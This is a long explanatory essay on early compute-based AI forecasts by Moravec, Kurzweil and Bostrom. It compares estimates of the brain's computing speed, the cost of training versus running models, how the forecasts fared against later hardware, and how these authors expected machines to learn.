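# Runtime brain-equivalent compute and training compute in early AI forecasts

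## What is the difference between running a mind and training one?

Forecasters have long based predictions of human-level artificial intelligence on computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published the best-known early forecasts between the 1980s and the 2000s, estimated how fast the human brain computes and asked when computers would match it. Their dates depended on how fast a computer must be to run a system that does what a human mind does. A separate question is how much computation it takes to produce such a system. That question has become at least as important, because developers now produce AI systems through long and costly training.

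### Speeds and totals

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures the total arithmetic a job takes, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed. Moravec used an older measure of speed, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is not quite a FLOP, since it may only move a number from one place to another, but one MIPS can stand for roughly a million operations per second when the estimates being compared differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

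A speed in FLOP/s can be compared with a total in FLOP only over a given length of time. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between states, puts this in terms of a stock and a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s, or 1e15 FLOP/s, performs 86,400 petaFLOP in the 86,400 seconds of a day. Over a year it performs about 3e22 FLOP, so it is big enough for a job of 3e23 FLOP only if its owner can wait about ten years.

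### What a language model costs to train and to run

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a program feeds the network a large body of text and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. Running the trained model is called inference.

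Two standard approximations give the cost of each stage, for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

- Training takes about 6ND FLOP in total.
- Running takes about 2N FLOP for each token.

The 2 comes from the two operations that each parameter requires per token: the computer multiplies a signal by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. Training includes this forward pass and adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how a small change to each parameter would have altered the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, or 4N, so training takes about 6N per token. Both rules leave out some work, mainly the comparisons between tokens in a long text. They also assume that the model uses every parameter for every token. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N should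 count only the parameters used.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a convenient example, though small by present standards. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The first rule gives 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP, for training. The second gives 3.5e11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, one copy of GPT-3 runs on 3.5e12 FLOP/s. Dividing the training total by this rate gives 9e10 seconds, so training took as much computation as running one copy for about 2,850 years, or 2,850 copies continuously for one year (own arithmetic, which counts operations and ignores idle hardware).

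Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. The ratio is 3D, so training takes about as much compute as running the model through three times its training text, whatever the model's size. In practice, the ratio grows with size only because developers train larger models on more text.

The petaFLOP/s machine could run about 285 copies of GPT-3 at once, at ten tokens a second each, but it would need ten years to train the model (own arithmetic, on the same assumptions). Several recent papers assign the same speed, 1e15 FLOP/s, to the human brain, though the evidence for that figure is much weaker than the evidence for the GPT-3 figures.

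### Why the brain has no agreed speed

Unlike computer chips, brains do not perform floating-point operations, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain depends on how its activity is converted into them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mentions two methods. One counts a single FLOP each time a neuron, or a connection between neurons, could fire. The other estimates how many FLOP/s a computer would need to model the activity of the brain's cells accurately. The second figure will usually be far higher, because the exact timing of signals and the chemistry around a cell can both affect what a neuron does.

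The fullest treatment of the problem is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts. Open Philanthropy's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, shows how high estimates go when a simulation must include every detail. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take 4e29 FLOP/s, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 1e43 for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. Estimates based on simple models of neurons are about 1e13. These figures span thirty orders of magnitude because people disagree about how much biology a computer can skip and still do what the brain does.

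Neuroscientists do not yet know how much that is. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. He also describes an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor whose workings they could observe and alter at will. The methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes later models of the worm that reproduce specific behaviours, but still lists the question of which biological details matter as unresolved.

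An expert's estimate depends a good deal on where they place the burden of proof. Some of the people Carlsmith spoke to start from simple models that have had some success and want a reason to add complexity. Others start from the full biophysics of the cell and want a reason to leave any of it out. Given the same evidence, the two groups' estimates can differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Carlsmith's four methods

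Carlsmith asked what speed would be *enough* to perform any cognitive task that the brain can perform, given the right software. He did not try to find the lowest such speed, or claim to have found the one speed "equivalent" to a brain, a notion he thinks has several incompatible meanings. The safest reading of "brain-equivalent computer" in a forecast is a computer fast enough to match what a brain does.

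Carlsmith's first method, to which he gives the most weight, adds up the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Carlsmith assumes a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. A separate count by neuron, with 1e11 neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, gives the same range. Open Philanthropy notes that several earlier authors assumed 10 or 100 firings a second. Those rates alone would raise the synapse-based result by one to three orders of magnitude.

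This budget also has to cover learning. People pick up new skills throughout their lives, and a system that matched them would need to as well, so Carlsmith's estimate of runtime compute includes the changes that experience makes at synapses. It excludes the compute needed to produce a system that can learn this way.

The second method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate and scales up. Moravec had done this with the retina, and scaling his figure by the brain's mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second. Scaling up from recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells, which need far more computation, gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith suspects that these networks use more arithmetic than the retina's job requires. He also tried the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier needs about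 1e9 FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so classifying at that rate takes about 1e10 FLOP/s. Scaling this to the whole brain requires guessing how much of the visual cortex such a task uses and how far the classifier falls short of human vision. With guesses he calls "very made-up", he gets a range of 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

The third method uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP for each bit it erases, then 7e21 FLOP/s is a ceiling on the compute required. That assumption may not hold, because a system can in principle compute while erasing very little. Carlsmith finds the ceiling believable mainly because the brain looks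 so inefficient by this standard. A single firing of a cortical neuron dissipates at least ten billion times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit.

The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. One rough comparison with a V100, a graphics processor that performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, suggests that the brain needs no more than that. Another comparison, by the research group AI Impacts, uses measurements of supercomputers and gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate closely and puts little weight on them.

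He judges it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 1e21. The central figure is therefore one person's careful judgement about an unsettled science. He warns that his choice of experts may have biased the result downwards. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs. This is a large assumption because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw speed does.

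### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most later papers use Carlsmith's figure or one close to it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* defers to his estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 1e16, gives the literature's range as 1e15 to 1e17, and says the question has "no canonical answer". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, converts Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s to 3e22 FLOP a year. It keeps that estimate for the brain but uses 1e24 FLOP a year, or about 3e16 FLOP/s, for running an AI that can do the hardest tasks, to allow for machines being less efficient than the brain. It
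gives this higher figure an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude in either direction.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), a preprint on brain-like hardware, gives higher figures for the human brain, of 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 FLOP/s by one calculation and 6.2e18 by another. The range assumes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per neuron at each step and 1,000 to 2,000 steps a second, the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire. With 86 billion neurons, the bottom of the range is a million FLOP/s per neuron (own arithmetic), which equals the upper limit of Carlsmith's budget per neuron. The preprint therefore describes a more elaborate model neuron working at its peak rate, and it gives little reason to think that matching human performance requires that detail or that rate. High figures are easier to defend for emulation, which must reproduce the brain's inner workings as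 well as its performance. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a biophysically detailed model of the human brain to need an exascale computer, which performs about 1e18 FLOP/s, to run in real time.

### Two uses for one number

Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts on the year in which the trend in computer hardware would reach the brain's speed. Critics objected that hardware is useless without the right software, and both men had further arguments in reply. Carlsmith restates the objection for machine learning. A developer needs hardware to train a system as well as to run it, and the training hardware can be out of reach long after the hardware to run the system has become cheap. His example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19, a billion times as much, to train.

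The restated objection improves on the original by putting at least a rough number on the difficulty of the software. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so an estimate of training compute is partly an estimate of how hard the software is to get. The estimate still depends on the compute needed to run the system, since training means running it many times, as when AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games against itself. For this reason, Carlsmith writes, brain estimates play a different role in training-based forecasts, such as the one his colleague Ajeya Cotra was then preparing, than they did in Moravec's and Kurzweil's. The forecaster has to multiply the brain's speed by the amount of experience a system needs before it can do what a person does, and that amount must be estimated separately.

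## What did Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom calculate, and what did they predict?

Hans Moravec spent his career on robot vision and drew on that work for his best-known estimate of the brain's speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers already knew how to do its job by computer. He worked out how fast a computer must run to do that job, then multiplied that speed by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's.

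### From the retina to the brain

The retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results onward through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries information about one small patch of the image: a difference in brightness between neighbouring points, which marks an edge, or between one moment and the next, which marks motion. Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the calculation runs as follows:

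- A million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions per image.
- Ten images a second take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 operations per second.

Moravec's estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of a group of about a thousand neurons without imitating each one.

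In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), several readers criticized the method and Moravec replied. Paul Hughes thought that structures inside each neuron might multiply the brain's computing power by 100. Moravec answered that he had based his estimate on the output of the whole retina, not on individual neurons, so it already included any computation inside the retina's cells. This is a good answer if the retina computes only edges and motion. If it computes more, his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina is too low, and the much higher figures that Carlsmith derived from models of retinal firing show how much the estimate could rise.

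Anders Sandberg argued against scaling from the retina to the brain by volume, because the retina is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to count neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. This smaller multiplier implies that Moravec's estimate is too large, although Sandberg concluded that it might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. His separate calculation, based on signals between clusters of cortical neurons, did give a higher figure of 1e16 operations per second.

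Moravec defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons need about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximise the computation in a given volume of tissue, regardless of the number of cells. He admitted that the retina might not be typical. Vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely, in which case his figure for the brain is too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and tissue without that constraint may do more computation per unit of volume, which would make his figure too low.

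He also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's special-purpose chips. That is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and took the near-equal match as support for the estimate.

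The comparison provides only slight support, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. A brain estimate of 1e13 would have implied an efficiency of about one-third, and one of 1e16 an efficiency of about one in 3,000 (own arithmetic). Either seems plausible for a brain that did not evolve to play chess. At most, the comparison is evidence against estimates below about 3e12, since Kasparov's brain would then have had less computing power than the machine he narrowly lost to.

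### How Moravec's figure rose a hundredfold

The 1998 estimate was Moravec's third. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits, and estimated that the brain performed about 1e12 operations per second. AI researchers were then using machines of about 1 MIPS, so the estimate implied that their computers were a million times too slow. His colleagues found that "horribly pessimistic". John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

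*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) contains an early form of the vision argument. Moravec estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as sharpening, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He lowered this factor to about 100,000, reasoning that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

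In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 1e13. His essay *The Universal Robot* gives the same figure as ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. By 1998 he was scaling by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This change raised his estimate to 1e14.

The estimate for the retina, a billion operations per second, did not change between 1988 and 1998, so the tenfold rise came entirely from how it was scaled up to the whole brain. The choice of scaling method may change the result by even more than a factor of ten, since scaling by the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would have given only 1e12 operations per second (own arithmetic).

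### Kurzweil and Bostrom count synapses

In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the connections between neurons, rather than on the retina as Moravec had. He assumed 100 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2e16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it would converse well enough for judges to take it for a person.

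The philosopher Nick Bostrom used both methods in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He multiplied 1e11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5e17, which he gave as 1e17 operations per second. He regarded this as close to an upper bound because the brain seems to be very redundant, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He took Moravec's 1e14 as the lower end of his range. He saw no reason to expect more redundancy in the retina than in the cortex, and if anything expected less, because evolution has had more opportunity to perfect a simple task like finding edges.

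In their synapse counts, Bostrom assumes 100 signals a second per synapse and Kurzweil assumes 200, both far more than Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1. At one signal a second, Kurzweil's 1e14 connections would carry 1e14 signals a second, which is Moravec's figure, and Bostrom's count would fall to 2.5e15 (own arithmetic). Much of the apparent disagreement among the three comes from the signal rates that Bostrom and Kurzweil assume.

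Bostrom estimated when the hardware would arrive by extrapolating from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5e12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach 1e14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 1e17 between 2015 and 2024. He thought Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, had little predictive value beyond about 2012, so by his own reasoning the 2015 to 2024 estimate was weakly supported. Leading AI laboratories might get this hardware up to ten years later than the owners of the fastest machines. Overall, he predicted that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

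| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine and price | Year of the hardware | Year of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 1e13 | Supercomputer, $10 million | Before 2010 | None given for this machine |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 1e13 | Personal computer, $1,000 | By 2030 | About 2028 to 2038, from the book's remarks |
| Moravec, 1998 | 1e14 | Home computer, $1,000 | Before 2030 | All human skills by about 2048; "around 2020" in a letter |
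| Bostrom, 1998, low estimate | 1e14 | Best supercomputer, no price set | 2004 to 2008 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 |
| Bostrom, 1998, high estimate | 1e17 | Best supercomputer, no price set | 2015 to 2024 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2e16 | Computer, $1,000 | About 2023 | 2029 |

### The price of the machine

*Mind Children* gives two dates for the same speed. Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the current rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 1e13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. A 10,000-fold drop in price takes about 13 halvings, which over 20 years implies one halving every 18 months (own arithmetic). At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed moves the date by only five years, and the factor of 200 between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates moves it by about 11.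 The choice between the two prices matters more, because it moves the date by about 20 years.

The first of Moravec's two reasons for choosing the cheap machine was economic. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial human when humans were plentiful and inexpensive, and that such machines were needed for physical simulations that no person could do. Human-like machines would make sense only when they cost less than humans. He suggested a price of about $1,000 for the "brain" but did not derive that figure. AI Impacts later set a stricter standard, under which human-level hardware must match the brain's computation at no greater cost than running a human brain.

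His second reason was the history of his own field. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. Their budgets fell as fast as the cost of computing, so the speed available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS for roughly thirty years. The world's fastest computers improved enormously over the same period, but most AI research gained nothing from them.

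Hanson argued that if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, a funder could accelerate it by dismissing most of the researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a simple model that starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS workstation. It assumes that full human performance requires 1e8 MIPS and that the cost of computing halves every year. The workstations reach the required speed in year 20, and the researchers then achieve AI. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on hardware brings this forward to year 17. Ten researchers who each had $10 million a year for hardware would have enough computing power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few people could do the necessary trial and error.

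In this model, concentrating a hundred times as much money gains only six years, because hardware is improving so fast. David Villa, another participant, asked why nobody would spend $20 million simply to prove that human-level AI was possible, or to get a machine that could help build better ones. Moravec thought it would really cost hundreds of millions of dollars and saw no sponsor willing to pay. He wrote that he was content to work patiently "towards AI around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner.

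### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the earlier of the two *Mind Children* dates famous as a failed prediction. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) uses a series of imaginary conversations to argue against forecasting AI from biological quantities of any kind. In the first, set in 1988, a fictional Moravec predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". He reasons that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and that supercomputers will reach this speed by about 2010, so AI should arrive around then.

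Other readers of Moravec objected to this account. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called it uncharitable and pointed to the book's second date, which was for a personal computer. He read the surrounding text as suggesting large effects from AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars, and later placed the book's general timeframe at 2030 to 2040. The essayist Gwern Branwen, commenting on the 1998 paper, read Moravec as treating cheap hardware as a precondition for serious research, without committing to how long that research would take. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, skimmed the book and found predictions of human-equivalent power in a personal computer within 40 years and of machines that surpass people in every important way within 50.

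Moravec's own writing supports the later dates. A section of *Mind Children* is headed "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", which points to 2028, and the book places a robot with astonishing powers of reasoning and roughly human perception and movement half a century ahead. In the sentence about 2010, Moravec predicts only when a machine of a given speed and price would exist. Yudkowsky added the step from that machine to working AI, which Moravec had reason to reject. Moravec recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s, when he was preparing the book, "even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely". Although he was recalling this many years later, the 1998 paper supports it. In one passage, he expected the supercomputers of about 2008 to be more than fast enough to match a brain, but he also expected their owners to use them for something else.

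Moravec's expectations for 2010 were modest. In the exchange with Hanson and others, he hoped that robots would move and perceive about as well as lizards by then. In *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he predicted that mobile robots as big as people would arrive in 2010.

Moravec's statements don't give a single date to replace 2010. "AI around 2020" comes from an informal letter. In the model he sent to Hanson, which he introduced as a simplification, success arrives in year 20. That is about 2016 if year 1 is 1997, when personal computers passed 100 MIPS (own arithmetic). In the 1998 paper, he predicted that computers would surpass people at every skill, including movement and social interaction, within another half-century. He told another correspondent that his forthcoming book laid out four decades of robot evolution that would roughly retrace the evolution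 of vertebrate minds. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list of interview questions written partly by AI, summarises his prediction as human-level AI by roughly 2040. The predictions mostly fall between 2020 and 2050, with the earlier ones tied to an affordable computer and the later ones to mastery of everything people do.

Moravec's 1978 essay does contain reasoning close to what Yudkowsky attributes to him. In it, Moravec thought existing electronics could close the millionfold gap in ten years and provide a means to human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He had in mind wiring together a million microprocessors for a few billion dollars, an effort he later compared to the Apollo programme. When no such programme appeared, he changed his forecast to human equivalence on a supercomputer in about 20 years, and later to human equivalence on machines that ordinary researchers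 could buy. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over the same period, which accounts for perhaps seven to ten years of the delay at the rates of improvement he assumed (own arithmetic). Most of the rest arose because he came to expect less money to be spent on such a machine.

The date affects how one scores the forecast, because a prediction of AI for 2010 has failed, while one for the 2030s or 2040s cannot be checked yet.

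### When the hardware arrived

In a footnote, Yudkowsky credits Moravec with almost exactly predicting when supercomputers would reach 1e13 operations per second, and gives the actual year as 2008. That date is too late, because the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers shows Japan's Earth Simulator at about 3.6e13 FLOP/s in June 2002. In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine on the list to pass 1e15 FLOP/s, a hundred times the predicted speed.

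Moravec's forecast was for a $10 million machine, so the cluster that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Apple desktop computers is a better test of it than the Earth Simulator, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By Moravec's account, the cluster cost about $6 million and performed more than 1e13 operations per second in a benchmark by 2004. He had expected such a machine before 2010, so supercomputers reached this level several years earlier than he forecast.

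Bostrom's dates were also accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 1e14 FLOP/s on the TOP500 list in June 2005, within his range of 2004 to 2008. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 1e17 in June 2018, within his range of 2015 to 2024. The list measures performance on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant decimal digits, so both machines reached these speeds at high precision.

The date when a $1,000 computer first reached 1e14 operations per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Graphics processors offer by far the most arithmetic for the money, and they run fastest on the 16-bit numbers common in neural networks, which carry about three significant digits. By the manufacturer's specifications, $1,000 first bought 1e14 16-bit operations per second between 2018 and 2020. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti reached about 1.1e14 in 2018, at list prices from $999, and its RTX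 3080 reached about 1.2e14 in 2020, at a list price of $699. Shops often charged more for both, and neither price includes the rest of the computer. Inflation roughly offsets these extra costs, since $1,000 in 1998 had the buying power of about $1,600 in 2020.

With 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven digits, the RTX 3080 performs only about 3e13 operations per second. In early 2025 the RTX 5080, at $999, reached about 5.6e13, a little over half of Moravec's figure. With 64-bit numbers it performs less than 1e12. Nvidia's $699 GTX 1080 Ti passed the lower target in *Mind Children*, 1e13, at 32-bit precision in 2017. On this measure that forecast, which Gwern calls "remarkably accurate", was about 13 years too cautious.

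These are peak rates for multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers, whereas Moravec took his MIPS figures from benchmark suites meant to represent the speed that most programs achieve. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each executing four instructions per cycle at five billion cycles a second, runs at about 3e11 instructions per second, or 300,000 MIPS (own arithmetic). By that measure, a $1,000 computer would still have to be about 300 times faster to reach the 1998 target and 30 times faster to reach the 1988 one.

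The graphics processor is still the fairer comparison, because finding edges in an image is repetitive, low-precision arithmetic, which these chips do well. Moravec also counted specialized hardware when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for the work of its chess chips, although its general-purpose processors could manage only about 1,000. By the same standard, his forecast of 1e14 operations per second in a home computer before 2030 came true up to a decade early, for programs that can use the graphics processor.

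Kurzweil's forecast fails even on the generous measure. In 2023, $1,000 bought about 2e14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a hundredth of the 2e16 he expected. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the gap would close in about 13 years, and $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain in the mid-2030s (own arithmetic).

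## How did the early forecasters expect a brain-sized computer to learn?

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all expected machines to learn much of their knowledge, and all three pointed out that engineers could copy what one machine had learned into others. Their writings therefore do not support the common criticism that they worked out how fast a mind runs but forgot that somebody has to train it. However, none of them estimated how many operations the learning would take.

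The idea of teaching a machine is older than the early forecasts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

### Moravec's learning robots

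Moravec expected learning to replace hand-written code as computers got faster. In a 1998 paper, he gave the example of programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, these programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from data. Speech recognition also shifted toward learning. Sphinx II, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, learned to detect words from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

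Moravec also had a biological reason to expect this. An insect's genome holds a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of each of its 100,000 neurons. The human genome holds only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, so most of the detail in a human brain must come from somewhere else. He thought the brain starts out as largely regular structures, which experience then trims into shape.

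Moravec expected robots to have an advantage over animals, which each have to learn for themselves. He called it "decoupling training from use". A big computer at the factory, perhaps a supercomputer with 1,000 times the power of the one inside a robot, would process the training data under human supervision. The manufacturer would then copy the results into any number of robots with modest processors. Moravec therefore saw training as a separate job that might need a much larger machine. AI companies now work in much the same way.

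Moravec's figure of 1,000 only compares the speeds of the two computers. He did not say how long the factory computer would have to run. If a human-level robot needs 1e14 operations per second, its factory computer would perform 1e17 per second. In a year, that is about 3e24 operations, or 1,000 years of the robot's own running time (own arithmetic). Including the factory computer in the forecast would hardly have changed Moravec's dates. If price rises in proportion to speed, it would cost about $1 million by the time a robot's "brain" cost $1,000, and a manufacturer could afford that.

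The proposal is in tension with his argument that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human. If the manufacturer can copy the result, the supercomputer produces as many artificial humans as there are machines to run them. The argument holds only because, around 2008, each copy would have needed its own supercomputer.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, described four generations of general-purpose robots:

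- The first, at 5,000 MIPS, would have roughly the mental power of a lizard. It would do simple chores by following its programs, and would fail or work badly in situations they did not cover.
- The second, at 100,000 MIPS, would be comparable to a mouse and would learn by conditioning. Its programs would offer alternatives at every step, such as gripping an object overhand or underhand. Other software would generate a positive signal when the robot did a job fast, for instance, and a negative one when it broke something. Over many repetitions the robot would come to favour whatever had worked.
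- The third, at 5 million MIPS, would be comparable to a monkey and would learn much faster, by rehearsing tasks in a simulation. The simulation would cover physical facts such as weight and texture, cultural ones such as what an object is for and where it belongs, and the goals and feelings of people and other robots.
- The fourth, at the human level of 100 million MIPS, would add programs that reason abstractly. The simulation would connect the symbols in those programs to real things.

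The software for these robots would come partly from programmers and partly from the robots' own experience, and sales of each generation would help pay for the next. Moravec warned that the simulators would be a huge undertaking, with thousands of programmers and many robots gathering experience. He described the labour and equipment needed but gave no figure for computation. His MIPS figures are the speeds of the robots' own computers and don't include training. A second-generation robot would learn no faster than it worked, because it would have to do a job to find out how the job went. Rehearsal in simulation removes that limit but requires computing power.

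Moravec believed that this route required no great theory. Evolution had reached human intelligence by small steps, through a chain of animals that could each survive, and he thought engineers could do the same through a series of robots that were each commercially viable. He expected computers to take over more of the search for good designs as they grew more powerful. He had already planned a machine for this purpose in the 1970s, made of a million microprocessors, which he described in 2004 as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". He wanted it to find the software as well as run it, yet he set its speed at 1e12 operations per second, his estimate at the time for running a single brain.

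### Kurzweil, Bostrom and the brain's own methods

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil expected to get the software by reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan it in finer and finer detail, work out the methods that each region uses, and program computers to use them. Such a machine would still have to learn, but only one machine would have to learn from scratch. Kurzweil gave the example of his own work on speech recognition, in which his team had spent years training one research computer on thousands of hours of recorded speech. Anyone could then load the trained patterns onto a personal computer in seconds.

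Kurzweil also expected machines to learn from far more material than any person could. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he imagined that computers would have read all the available literature by 2029. He recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* that he first gave the 2029 date in that book. He did not convert either this example or the thousands of hours of speech into a number of operations. He used the hours of speech to illustrate the patience that training demands, and still based his hardware forecast on the speed of one brain.

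Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a machine with enough computing power and the right program could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and with the objects around it. Engineers would have to give it sensory input, a suitable initial structure and the right learning rules. He thought the input was easy to provide, since they could already connect a neural network to cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs.

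The initial structure was a more serious problem, because researchers would have to discover and copy any complicated wiring that was inborn. Bostrom thought the evidence suggested that mental abilities do not each depend on their own wiring of this kind. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one region of cortex can learn another's function, the genes probably do not specify either function in much detail.

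He noted that engineers usually trained networks by backpropagation, which works out how each connection contributed to an error. He considered it a poor candidate for human-level AI. It worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but training time tended to "increase dramatically" as networks grew, and it needed a correct answer to compare with each output. He hoped for more from the brain's own learning rules, of which there might be only two or three. He thought neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012, though he called this a wild guess.

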